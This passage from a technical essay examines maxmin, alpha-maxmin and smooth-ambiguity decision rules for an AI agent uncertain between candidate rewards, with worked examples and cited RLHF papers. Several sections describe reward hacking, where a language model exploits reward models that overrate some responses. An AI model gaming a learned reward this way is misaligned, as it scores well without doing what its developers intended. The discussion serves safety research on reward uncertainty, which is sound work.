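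Neither condition is stated in terms of a worst case or a set of probabilities. Both follow from full independence, so an expected-utility maximizer satisfies all six axioms. Its set of probabilities contains just one weighting.

### From the axioms to a set of weightings

The proof begins with constant options, for which certainty independence is the same as full independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function u. Continuity and monotonicity ensure that every other option has a certainty equivalent, a constant option that is equally good. Let a list an option's utilities in the various states, and let I(a) be the utility of that option's certainty equivalent. The task is to show that I is a minimum of averages.

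Certainty independence makes I simple to work with. Multiplying all the utilities in a by a positive number multiplies I(a) by that number, and adding a constant to all of them adds the constant to I(a). Uncertainty aversion supplies an inequality:

I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b)

When a and b are equally good, this is just the axiom for even mixtures. When they are not, the proof adds a constant to the worse one to bring it level, applies the axiom, and takes the constant off again. In the example, A is worth 20 and C is worth 32. Adding 12 to A's scores raises them to 112 and 12, and its value to 32. Mixing this improved A evenly with C must then give at least 32. Half of the added 12 points is in the mixture, so an even mixture of the original A and C must be worth at least 26, the average of 20 and 32. (It is actually worth 44.)

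The weightings can be derived geometrically. With two candidate rewards, each option is a point on a graph, with its R1 score on one axis and its R2 score on the other. By the inequality, the points at least as good as a given option form a convex region. Through any point on the edge of this region, one can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. Since higher scores never make an option worse, the line's slope corresponds to two nonnegative weights, which can be scaled to add up to 1 and so form a weighting. This weighting gives the option on the edge the same value as the agent does, and it gives no option a lower value than the agent does. Gilboa and Schmeidler collect the weightings for all such options and take the smallest closed convex set that contains them. For each option, I is the lowest value that any weighting in this set gives it.

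They also prove that the set is unique. If two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a weighting that the other lacked, and some option would have a lower minimum over the first set than over the second. But that option has a constant certainty equivalent, whose value is the same under both sets. The option's minimum over each set must equal that value, so the two minimums cannot differ.

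If there are two candidate rewards, an observer can find the set of plausible weights with two questions. If the agent treats an option worth 100 under R1 and 0 under R2 as equal to a sure 20, the lowest plausible weight on R1 is 0.2. If it also values the reverse option at 20, the lowest plausible weight on R2 is 0.2, so the highest on R1 is 0.8. This kind of measurement doesn't require roulette wheels. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues derive the same rule using prizes spaced at equal steps of utility, which they find by checking which improvement in one event exactly makes up for a fixed loss in another.

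Schmeidler's own theory, Choquet expected utility, replaces probabilities with a capacity, which gives each group of states a number between 0 and 1. A group never gets a smaller number than a group inside it, but the numbers for separate groups need not add up to the number for those groups combined. An option's value is its lowest score plus each improvement on that score multiplied by the capacity of the states in which the improvement occurs. If R1 and R2 each have a capacity of 0.2, A is worth 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 and C is worth 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32, the same values as with weights from 0.2 to 0.8.

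The two theories overlap in this way whenever the preferences in Schmeidler's theory satisfy uncertainty aversion. But with three or more candidates, there are sets of weightings that no capacity can describe. Suppose the agent knows only that R2 is at least twice as likely as R3. A capacity built from the lowest probability of each group records that R3's weight is at most one third, but not that it is at most half of R2's. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), an economics paper, calls maxmin the more tractable of the two and "arguably more intuitive".

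### What the set means

The theorem shows only that the agent chooses as if it had the set C, so a wide set could reflect poor information, great caution, or some of each. One natural reading treats C as the agent's knowledge, so that the weightings in it are possible and the rest are not. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a reading of this kind, in which C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. On that reading, their axioms support the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where a prior distribution does not exist or is unknown.

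Siniscalchi illustrates the difficulty with the three-colour urn. One person takes the chance of each unknown colour to be between 1/6 and 1/2 and uses the maxmin rule. Another allows any chance from 0 to 2/3, but values each bet at three quarters of its lowest expected utility plus one quarter of its highest. The two people make the same choices. Similarly, an agent that allows every weighting of R1 and R2, and values each option at 80% of its lowest expected utility plus 20% of its highest, makes the same choices as a maxmin agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8. Both value A at 20, B at 40 and C at 32.

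Siniscalchi proposes counting a probability distribution as a "plausible prior" only if, within some group of options, the agent's choices maximize expected utility under that distribution and no other. This condition is much stricter than membership of C. In the example, only the weights 0.2 and 0.8 qualify, because the agent uses 0.2 for every option that does better under R1 and 0.8 for every option that does better under R2. The definition gives the same answer whichever formula is used to describe the agent, but it doesn't show whether an agent uses 0.2 because its evidence rules out anything lower or because it is only moderately cautious. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that formal inference from purely behavioural data cannot establish anything beyond behaviour.

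*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) makes the agent's information part of the theory. The agent is told that the true probabilities lie in a set P, and it has preferences over pairs of a set and an option, so it can compare the same bet under more and less precise information. In the paper's theorem, the agent applies the maxmin rule to a selected set φ(P). Two further axioms ensure that φ(P) lies inside P. The first is that an agent told the exact probabilities cares only about the resulting chances of each prize. The second is that if option f is at least as good as option g under every distribution in P, it is at least as good under P as a whole.

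The agent's caution then depends on how much of P it selects. Gajdos and colleagues call agent A more averse to imprecision than agent B if A prefers exact probabilities to imprecise information about the same bet whenever B does. Under their axioms, this holds exactly when A's selected set always contains B's. A and B may have quite different attitudes to risk.

In a more specific version of the theory, the agent shrinks P towards its centre, a point s(P) known as the Steiner point:

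V(P, f) = ε · (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) · (expected utility at s(P))

Setting ε = 0 gives expected utility, and setting ε = 1 gives the minimum over all of P. If every weight on R1 from 0 to 1 is possible, the centre is 0.5, and ε = 0.6 produces the set from 0.2 to 0.8. If better evidence narrowed the possible weights to between 0.3 and 0.7, the same ε would produce the set from 0.38 to 0.62, and the agent would choose C, worth 42.8, over B. With ε = 1, C would be worth only 38, and the agent would still choose B.

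This is useful to a designer, who has to write down the set and has no earlier choices to infer it from. The evidence determines P and the designer's wish for caution determines ε, so the designer can revise either without changing the other. However, the centre brings back the problem of how to list the candidates. If every weighting is possible and the designer splits R1 into two candidates that score the options identically, the centre gives each of the three candidates a weight of one third. At ε = 0.6, A then rises from 20 to about 27 and C falls from 32 to 28. Gajdos and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. Their agent may prefer a bet on black from an urn of black and white balls to a bet on red from an urn of four colours, even if it knows nothing about the proportions in either urn.

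Splitting a candidate reward into two copies does not affect the plain minimum, because the second copy cannot lower any option's worst score. But a single new candidate can change the agent's choice, however poorly it fits the training data. One far-fetched reward that scores B at −1,000 would be enough to put the agent off B. To ignore such a reward or give it little influence, the agent has to limit the weight it can have by using a smaller set of priors.

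### Three different minimums

"Worst case" can refer to several different calculations when an option has more than one possible outcome. Write y for the outcome and r for a candidate reward, and suppose that every weighting is allowed. The maxmin rule goes by the minimum of expected returns, which averages over outcomes before it looks for the worst candidate:

min over r of E[r(y)]

The expected minimum reverses the order. It gives each outcome its lowest score under any candidate, and then averages those scores:

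E[min over r of r(y)]

The worst outcome is the lowest score that any candidate reward gives to any possible outcome, without averaging. All three calculations agree for A, B and C because each has only one outcome. To see how they can differ, suppose the agent has two more options. It could hire a contractor who is equally likely to carry out A or C, or it could hold the festivals outdoors. Outdoor festivals are worth 50 under both rewards if the weather is dry and nothing if it rains, and the chance of rain is 10%.

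| Option | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Outdoor festivals | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The contractor is worth 60 on average if R1 is true and 40 if R2 is true, so the minimum of expected returns is 40. The expected minimum instead uses A's score under R2, which is 0, and C's score under R1, which is 20. This treats the contractor as if R2 would be true whenever A happened and R1 whenever C happened. That is too pessimistic, because only one reward is true and it doesn't depend on what the contractor does. The expected minimum can never be higher than the minimum of expected returns.

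Engineers use both calculations in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give responses that score well under a reward learned from people's judgements. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. The method computes the minimum of expected returns by averaging the features over the model's responses and then finding the worst weights in a region around the estimated ones, so a single reward applies to all the responses.

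*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead works out one cautious reward for each response:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the possible rewards. r̃ is close to their mean when β is very large and close to the lowest of them when β is near zero, in which case the training objective becomes the expected minimum. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes a related method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward so that the result does not exceed the true reward. Methods like these are practical because they give each response a single number, which an ordinary training algorithm can maximize. However, they cannot account for cases where the uncertainties of different responses offset each other, as they do for the contractor.

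### The Game of Drawers

The outdoor festivals beat B under the maxmin rule even though they might be rained off. Nate Soares, in *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that argues against the rule, constructed a more dramatic case. A player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. The bets inside have known odds:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | $2 for certain |
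| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | $10 for certain |

Suppose the player counts each dollar as one unit of utility and considers any probability for the boxes plausible. Drawer A is worth at least 3 and drawer B at least 2, so the maxmin rule chooses drawer A, which gives the player a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Soares expects that most people would choose drawer B, which cannot lose money. An expected-utility maximizer who counted dollars in the same way and thought the boxes equally likely would also choose drawer B, since it would be worth 6 and drawer A only 4. Such a maximizer would choose drawer A only if the probability of Box 2 were below one sixth.

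The maxmin rule guards against ambiguity, which here concerns only which box the player faces. Both drawers have their lowest expected utility in Box 1, so the player acts as if certain of facing it and maximizes expected utility. Soares writes that the rule "selects a single type of uncertainty against which to play defensively". A rule based on the worst outcome would choose drawer B.

The result depends on counting dollars as utility. Someone with $10,000 in total wealth and logarithmic utility would find drawer A worse than nothing in either box, so the maxmin rule would choose drawer B. Soares also thinks the utility function should account for caution about losses. In maxmin expected utility, the function u represents the agent's attitude to risk and the set C represents its response to ambiguity, so widening C cannot make up for a u that gives too little weight to large losses.

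If an agent with candidate rewards treats their scores as utilities, it has no separate u in which to put this caution. If R1 and R2 both understate the harm of an accident, whether rare or likely, the agent will accept the risk of that accident at the odds their scores imply, even if its set contains every weighting of the two. Its designers therefore have to get the scores for gambles right within each candidate, and knowing which outcomes are better than others does not determine those scores. For example, an agent could correctly learn that winning $99,300 is better than winning $2, and that both are better than losing $1,000, and still open drawer A.

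## Alpha-maxmin: pessimism as an adjustable weight

The maxmin rule values an option by its lowest expected utility, so it makes no difference how good the option might turn out to be. Alpha-maxmin counts the highest expected utility as well. The agent finds both ends of the range over its set C of plausible weightings and averages them, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst:

V(f) = α · [min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s))] + (1 − α) · [max over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s))]

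Setting α = 1 gives maxmin, and α = 0 gives maxmax, which considers only the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the idea in 1951 for choices without any probabilities. According to *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), he also suggested extending it to sets of probabilities in 1951. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) applies the rule to a central planner and notes that it is practical because the planner needs only a set of distributions and a value for α, and doesn't have to assign probabilities or penalties to the distributions.

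Some authors put their parameter on the best case instead. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), which is about deciding who should receive a treatment, uses a parameter that measures optimism, so 0 is the most cautious setting. Subtracting such a parameter from 1 gives α.

If every weighting of R1 and R2 is plausible, A is worth 100(1 − α), B is worth 40 and C is worth 80 − 60α.

| α | A | B | C | Choice |
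|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 80 | A |
| 0.4 | 60 | 40 | 56 | A |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 44 | C |
| 0.8 | 20 | 40 | 32 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 20 | B |

A is best when α is below 1/2, C when it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and B when it is above 2/3.

Only an option's highest and lowest scores affect its value. A third candidate that scored A at 70, B at 40 and C at 50 would change nothing. An option worth 100 under nine candidates and 0 under one gets the same value as an option worth 100 under one and 0 under nine. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (2011, first published in 1972), Arrow and Hurwicz defended this as the right way to treat complete ignorance. If the agent knows nothing about which candidate is true, the number of candidates on each side is not evidence, since listing the same possibilities differently would change that number. If the nine came from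 independent sources, their agreement might well be evidence, but the agent would then have grounds to rule out some weightings of the candidates.

### Why choices do not reveal α

An agent's choices cannot show how much of its caution comes from α and how much from the width of C, and with two candidates it is easy to see why. Suppose the plausible weights on R1 run from m − h to m + h, and an option scores a under R1 and b under R2. Its expected utility is ma + (1 − m)b in the middle of the interval, and differs from this by h|a − b| at the two ends. Averaging the ends gives

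V = ma + (1 − m)b − (2α − 1)h|a − b|

so α and h matter only through the product (2α − 1)h. This is why a maxmin agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the same choices as an agent with α = 0.8 that allows every weighting: the product is 0.3 for both. It is also 0.3 for an agent with α = 0.875 and weights from 0.1 to 0.9. With two candidates, then, an α between 1/2 and 1 does nothing that maxmin with a narrower set would not do. At α = 1/2 the last term vanishes, and the agent maximizes expected utility at the middle weighting, however wide its set is.

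Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, prove a similar result for any finite number of states. Unless the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer, its choices show whether α is above, below or equal to 1/2. If α is above or below 1/2, several values may fit the agent's choices, each with its own set of weightings. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, shows that these values form a closed interval. For the three agents above, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1, because a smaller α would need a set that includes negative weights.

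Two agents with different values of α and different sets of weightings can make identical choices until they learn something, and then diverge. In an example from Frick and colleagues, restated here for three candidate rewards, a maxmin agent's weightings range from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A more hopeful agent has α = 3/4 and a wider set, from (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) to (1/6, 5/12, 5/12). They make identical choices, and both value an option worth 100 under R1 and nothing otherwise at 33.3. Evidence then rules out R3, and each agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every weighting in its set. The maxmin agent now values the option at 50 and the hopeful one at about 44, so only the maxmin agent would choose it over a guaranteed 47. An observer could not have predicted this difference from their earlier choices.

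### Axioms that separate caution from knowledge

In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002, journal version 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to separate the ambiguity an agent perceives from its attitude toward that ambiguity, using only its choices. They keep the axioms of maxmin except uncertainty aversion, so the agent may like or dislike mixtures. They call f unambiguously better than g if mixing both with any third option, in any proportion, never reverses the ranking. This is the case when f is better than g under every weighting in a certain set, and they interpret that set as the ambiguity the agent perceives.

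Every agent that satisfies the remaining axioms values options by a weighted average of the worst and best cases over this set, but the weight can vary from option to option. Two options must share a weight if their expected utilities rank the weightings in the same order. With two candidates, for example, options that do better under R1 share one weight, and options that do better under R2 share another. A further axiom makes the weight constant by requiring the agent to be indifferent between any two options with the same lowest and highest expected utility over the set. Both α and the set are then unique.

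But the axiom almost never holds when there are finitely many states, as is always the case for an agent with a finite list of candidate rewards. Eichberger, Grant, Kelsey and Koshevoy showed in 2011 that the only α-maxmin agents that then satisfy it are pure pessimists, pure optimists and expected-utility maximizers. For example, with two candidates, when the agent has α = 0.8 and allows every weighting, the method recovers only the set from 0.2 to 0.8 and an α of 1, wrongly attributing all of the agent's moderation to knowledge.

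Frick and colleagues solve the problem by observing two rankings. The first is the ranking an agent gives when it is forced to choose. The second contains only the comparisons the agent finds uncontroversial, meaning that one option is at least as good as the other under every plausible weighting. Suppose two agents, when forced, both treat option A as equal to a sure 20. One finds A uncontroversially better than any sure score below 20 and worse than any above 80. Its weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, so its α must be 1. The other finds no sure score between 0 and 100 uncontroversially better or worse than A, so it allows every weighting and its α is 0.8.

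The axiom that connects the two rankings compares options with sure scores. Option f is more secure than g if f uncontroversially beats every sure score that g uncontroversially beats. It has more potential if every sure score that uncontroversially beats f also uncontroversially beats g. An agent must choose f when f is more secure and has more potential. C is more secure than A but has less potential, so the axiom leaves that choice open and α determines it. Updating is also well defined because there is only one set to update, although the theorem allows α to change with new information.

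Frick and colleagues suggest that, for people, one might detect the uncontroversial comparisons by charging a small fee for the right to revise a choice later and seeing when nobody pays. Other foundations also start from more than one ranking. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) derives a cautious and a hopeful self from an incomplete preference. *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues, 2024) takes the two selves as given and treats α-maxmin as a compromise between them. Hartmann uses only one ranking, but his axioms specify a particular α and do not cover α = 1/2.

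A designer who writes α and C into an agent knows both, but the difficulty arises for anyone who wants to copy them from a person or check them from the agent's behaviour.

### What the best case adds

Under maxmin, a far-fetched candidate reward can deter the agent from an option but can never make one attractive. With any α below 1, it can also make an option attractive if it overestimates that option by enough. Suppose R3 scores a bizarre project at 1,000, R1 and R2 score it at 0, and all three score B at 40. If every weighting is allowed and α is 0.9, the project is worth 100 and the agent prefers it to B. Raising α to 0.97 would prevent this, but not if R3 scored the project at 10,000.

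This matters because an optimizer tends to find overestimates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that training on the lowest score from several reward models protects the system as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. If the system trains on the highest score instead, a single overestimate can do damage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a language model trained on the average score quickly finds responses that some, but not all, of the reward models score too highly. The best-case term in alpha-maxmin raises the score of such responses.

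It also makes the objective harder to optimize. Suppose the agent divides a budget between a mural and a library. Spending the whole budget on the mural scores 100 under R1, and spending it all on the library scores 200 under R2. Partial spending earns a proportional score, and all other scores are 0, including everything under R3. The worst case is then 0 for every division, so at α = 0.8 the value is one fifth of the best case. Spending everything on the mural has a value of 20 and spending everything on the library has a value of 40, but spending two thirds on the mural and one third on the library has a value of only about 13. An algorithm that starts with nearly all the budget on the mural and makes small improvements will stop at 20 instead of reaching 40.

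The alpha-maxmin objective in this example is not concave. The maxmin objective always is, so under maxmin a division that no small change can improve is the best one overall. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* also notes that the Hurwicz rule is computationally harder than maxmin when α is strictly between 0 and 1. The example needs the third candidate because with only two, any α above 1/2 is equivalent to maxmin and the problem does not arise.

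### A test on a sailing boat

Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, built an adjustable attitude to ambiguity into a planning algorithm, Ambiguity Attitude Graph Search (AAGS). The planner is given its reward but has to learn the effects of its actions by sampling a simulator. A few samples are consistent with many different models of those effects.

AAGS therefore leaves some probability unassigned. It might put 10% on one outcome and 30% on another and leave the remaining 60% to be split between them in any way, so the first outcome's probability is between 10% and 70%. When it has few samples, it also sets some probability aside for a catch-all that includes the best and worst possible rewards. It does not need to list the unseen outcomes in between, because they would not change either extreme. It then calculates the lowest and highest expected value of each action from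 these ranges and averages the two. The attitude setting affects the final choice and the values that the planner passes back through its search, but the planner always uses the highest expected value to decide which action to sample next.

In the main test, a simulated boat had to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid with damaging reefs around the edge. Its broken rudder allowed only turns of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. The wind in each cell had a 10% chance of shifting direction, so the same situation almost never occurred twice. In 500 trials with random starting points and goals, Beard and colleagues compared AAGS with UCT, a standard planner that is neutral about ambiguity, and GBOP, an existing robust planner.

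At moderate settings AAGS could earn about 10% more reward than UCT. With all the weight on the worst case it earned considerably less. Full pessimism did keep the boat almost entirely off the reefs, but so did UCT, so the lost reward bought little extra safety. GBOP often got stuck in the reefs, perhaps because its models were uninformative when the wind was so changeable. Full optimism also did badly, because the boat took needless gambles. (Anyone reusing the algorithm should check the direction of the dial: the paper's main formula puts α on the best case, and its pseudocode puts α on the worst.)

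The result is a good argument against treating full pessimism as the safe default, but it may not carry over to candidate rewards, because some of the benefit of optimism probably comes from exploration. In a separate demonstration, a fully cautious planner sometimes had to look 100 steps ahead to find a valuable target, while more optimistic planners that looked only 10 steps ahead moved into unfamiliar areas and learned what was there. But an agent that covers a town in smiling faces does not learn from doing so whether R1 or R2 is true, unless somebody tells it.

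Later work has used both extremes without testing an average of them. For example, *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate from a set of plausible models but keeps them separate.

### Who could set α

AAGS leaves the choice of α to its user. The designers of an agent with candidate rewards could choose it by asking what guaranteed score they would consider as good as 100 under one candidate and 0 under the other, if they knew nothing about which of the two was true. An answer of 20 means that α is 0.8. The answer may not need to be precise, since any α above 2/3 leads to B in the example. This method assumes that the two rewards share a common scale.

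One argument for α = 1/2 is that it treats possible gains and losses alike. Suppose an action would change things by somewhere between −10 and +30 points compared with doing nothing. Applied to this difference, the rule recommends acting whenever α is below 3/4, while full pessimism would reject the action even if the range were −1 to +1,000. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* points out that, among the criteria it considers for choosing treatments, only minimax regret and the equal-weight Hurwicz rule, applied to the treatment's effect, are symmetric in this way. Whether symmetry is desirable depends on whether the losses are harder to undo than the gains, which designers may know even when they don't know the true reward.

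Measuring α in people is less promising, because people do not seem to have a single α. Ghirardato and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Tversky in which pedestrians in Berkeley would pay about $41 on average for bets on the temperature in San Francisco with a $100 prize, but only about $25 for matching bets on Istanbul. Xue (2017), in *Preferences with changing ambiguity aversion*, lets the weight on the worst case vary with the option, so that it can fall as a person becomes better off. This flexibility makes the identification problem worse, because if one set of weightings fits someone's choices, every larger set also fits them with a suitably adjusted weight.

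Designers could also tune α by results. *Pessimism's Paradox* does something similar for a different parameter, the strength of conservatism β in a language model's initial training. It defines the best β as the one that minimizes

(damage from reward hacking) − λ · (quality after the initial training)

where reward hacking means scoring well on the learned reward without doing what it was meant to measure. This still leaves somebody to choose λ, the value of quality relative to damage. Measuring the damage also takes some independent knowledge of the true reward, which is what an agent with several candidates lacks. Designers can get that knowledge for practice tasks, where they know what they want, and an α tuned there is worth using to the extent that the candidates go wrong in new situations in the same way as they did in practice.

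## The smooth ambiguity model

Maxmin and alpha-maxmin use only the lowest and highest expected utility of an option. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that also counts everything in between. The agent considers several probability models possible and has a second-order belief μ, which gives each model π a probability of being the right one. It works out an option's expected utility under each model, passes the result through an increasing function φ, and averages:

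V(f) = Σ_π μ(π) φ(Σₛ π(s) u(f(s)))

With candidate rewards, each candidate r takes the place of a model. If J_r(f) is the expected return of option f under r, and w(r) is the weight on r, then

V(f) = Σ_r w(r) φ(J_r(f)).

If φ is linear, the agent averages an option's scores under the candidates. If φ is concave, each extra point adds less than the one before, so a gain under one candidate does not make up for an equal loss under another where the option already does worse. The agent then prefers a sure score of 50 to an option that the true reward is equally likely to score at 100 or 0. Klibanoff and colleagues show that, in their model, a concave φ is equivalent to ambiguity aversion and a convex φ to ambiguity seeking.

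A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), where θ is a number of points and a smaller θ means more caution. An option's certainty equivalent is then

−θ ln Σ_r w(r) exp(−J_r/θ).

For C at θ = 20 and equal weights, the two exponentials are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−4) = 0.018. Their average is 0.193, and −20 ln 0.193 is 32.9.

| θ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | B |
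| 20 | 13.7 | 40 | 32.9 | B |
| 100 | 38.0 | 40 | 45.6 | C |
| very large | 50 | 40 | 50 | C, barely |

The agent switches from B to C at a θ of about 42. It never chooses A, because C has the same average and its scores are closer together.

The number of candidates that give an option a high or low value now matters. With ten equally weighted candidates and θ = 20, an option worth 100 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth has a certainty equivalent of 44.9, compared with 2.1 for an option worth 100 under one and 0 under the other nine.

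### Mean minus variance

When an option's scores are close together compared with θ, the exponential rule is nearly the same as subtracting a penalty for variance. Let m be the option's mean score across the candidates, σ² the variance, and d the difference between one candidate's score and m. Then

exp(−(m + d)/θ) ≈ exp(−m/θ) · (1 − d/θ + d²/2θ²).

The differences average to zero, so averaging over the candidates leaves exp(−m/θ) · (1 + σ²/2θ²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −θ gives

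certainty equivalent ≈ m − σ²/(2θ).

The variance of A is 2,500 and that of C is 900. At θ = 100 the formula gives 37.5 for A and 45.5 for C, very close to the exact values. At θ = 20 it gives 27.5 for C and −12.5 for A, which is below A's worst score. The formula's value can also fall when a score improves. If A's score under R1 rose from 100 to 150, the formula's value for A would drop to −65.6, while the exact value would rise slightly. A designer who uses a variance penalty as a shortcut should therefore keep θ large compared with the spread of the scores.

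For other functions, −φ″(m)/φ′(m) takes the place of 1/θ. Klibanoff and colleagues call this ratio the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. It is constant for the exponential function, so adding the same number of points to every score never changes the ranking. They prove that only linear and exponential functions have this property. (The exponential version also ranks options exactly as multiplier preferences do.)

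They also prove that the ranking approaches maxmin as the coefficient grows without limit. As this happens, the weights matter less and less. No single term can exceed the whole sum, so for every candidate r,

certainty equivalent ≤ J_r + θ ln(1/w(r)).

Suppose a far-fetched candidate reward with a weight of one in a million scores B at −1,000. At θ = 20, this lowers the value of B from 40 to about −724, whereas it would lower the plain average by only a thousandth of a point. A tiny weight is therefore not enough to keep a far-fetched candidate from determining a cautious agent's choices. The designer also has to limit how low a candidate can score an option.

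### The logarithmic mix

Armstrong suggests that an AI that cannot tell whether it should produce happy people or videos of happy people could maximize log(R1) + log(R2). He expects this to produce many videos but also many happy people. This is the smooth rule with φ = log and equal weights, so an option's certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of its two scores, √(R1 × R2). A is worth 0, while B and C are each worth 40.

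To see why the mix produces some of each, suppose the agent spends a share s of its budget on pictures and the rest on making people happier, so that R1 = 100s and R2 = 80(1 − s). An agent that averages the rewards spends everything on pictures. The logarithmic mix splits the budget equally, and would still do so if R2 were divided by four, because that only subtracts a constant from log(R2). The mix therefore needs no common unit for the rewards, unlike the average, the minimum and minimax regret.

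It does need a zero point for each reward. Adding 10 to every score breaks the tie in favour of C, while subtracting 10 breaks it in favour of B and leaves A's score under R2 without a logarithm. The agent also becomes less cautious as scores rise, because the coefficient of ambiguity aversion is 1/x. With 1,000 points added to every score, C comes first and B last. The decline in caution is similar to that in the experiments where people became less ambiguity-averse as they became better off.

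### Averaging before or after φ

The smooth rule averages over an option's possible outcomes first and applies φ afterwards. Applying φ to each outcome gives a different rule:

| | Formula |
|---|---|
| φ of expected return | Σ_r w(r) φ(E[r(y)]) |
| φ of each outcome | Σ_r w(r) E[φ(r(y))] |

The contractor is equally likely to carry out A or C, so its expected return is 60 under R1 and 40 under R2. At θ = 20, the smooth rule values the contractor at 47.6, more than B. If φ were applied to each outcome instead of to each expected return, the scores would be 100 and 20 under R1 and 0 and 80 under R2, and the contractor's value would be only 21.1.

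The second formula describes ordinary risk aversion. Under this formula, an agent that knew R1 was true would value a coin toss between 100 and 0 at 13.7, even though the toss is not ambiguous. Under the smooth rule, the agent would value it at 50. Applying φ to each outcome makes the agent an expected-utility maximizer with a more concave utility function, so the formula cannot reproduce Ellsberg's choices.

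This mistake is easy to make with the logarithmic mix. A programmer might define log(R1) + log(R2) as a new reward and train an ordinary agent to maximize its expected value, which means taking the logarithms of each outcome's rewards before averaging. The contractor would then be infinitely bad, because A might happen and R2 gives A a score of 0. Taking logarithms of the expected returns instead gives the contractor a value of 49.

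### Betting on which model is right

The original axioms start from two kinds of choice. Choices among lotteries with known odds reveal the utility function u. Choices among bets on which model is right, called second-order acts, reveal the belief μ and another utility function, v. The axioms assume that the agent maximizes expected utility in both kinds of choice. A further axiom connects them by treating any ordinary option as a second-order act that pays, under each model, the option's certainty equivalent under that model. Together, these axioms give the smooth rule with φ = v ∘ u⁻¹, so φ converts utilities measured by u into utilities measured by v. A concave φ means that the agent is more cautious when betting on which model is right than when betting on a roulette wheel.

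Someone has to be able to settle such bets, but nobody can look up the true probability of a financial crisis. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that any verifiable event connected with the model can settle them, such as one of several experts turning out to be the best informed. For candidate rewards, the event might be how the designers answer when asked which reward they meant.

A designer must also decide what counts as a model. The agent could treat each plausible weighting of R1 and R2 as a model, instead of R1 and R2 themselves. Suppose it thinks the weight on R1 is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A is then worth 20 or 80, and C is worth 68 or 32. At θ = 20, the certainty equivalent of C is 42.8, so the agent prefers C to B, although R1 and R2 are still equally likely overall and θ has not changed.

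### Epstein's urns

*A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) began a dispute that also centres on what counts as a model. Epstein imagines a colour urn with one red ball and two others that are blue or green. A draw from a second urn, the label urn, determines the colours of those two. The label urn contains one ball marked r and two marked b or g, in unknown proportion. If r is drawn, the colour urn's other two balls are one blue and one green. If b is drawn, both are blue, and if g is drawn, both are green.

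Epstein argues that people who avoid bets on blue should also avoid bets on the label b, perhaps more strongly, because they know even less about the labels. But a bet on the label is a bet on which model of the colour urn is right. The axioms require expected utility for such bets, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern.

Epstein next questions whether φ measures a person's attitude separately from their beliefs. Suppose the label urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them marked r, and the bettor learns that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 marked g. A bet on blue is now less ambiguous and should be worth more. But the bettor thinks all three labels are equally likely before and after the news, so μ doesn't change, and only a change in φ could explain the higher value. If φ depends on the bettor's information, economists have no reason to use a φ measured with urns in models of the stock market,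 as several had done.

In the last variation, the bettor learns that μ is the correct distribution. This removes the ambiguity, but μ and φ have not changed, so the bettor is still reluctant to bet on blue. Epstein regards this reluctance as an error in combining known probabilities, whereas caution about unknown ones is arguably reasonable.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's models leave out information that the bettor has. The models describe the colour urn but not what is in the label urn. They therefore make each possible composition of the label urn a model. With six balls, two of them marked r, there are five compositions:

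| Balls marked b | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of label b | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Chance of a blue ball | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

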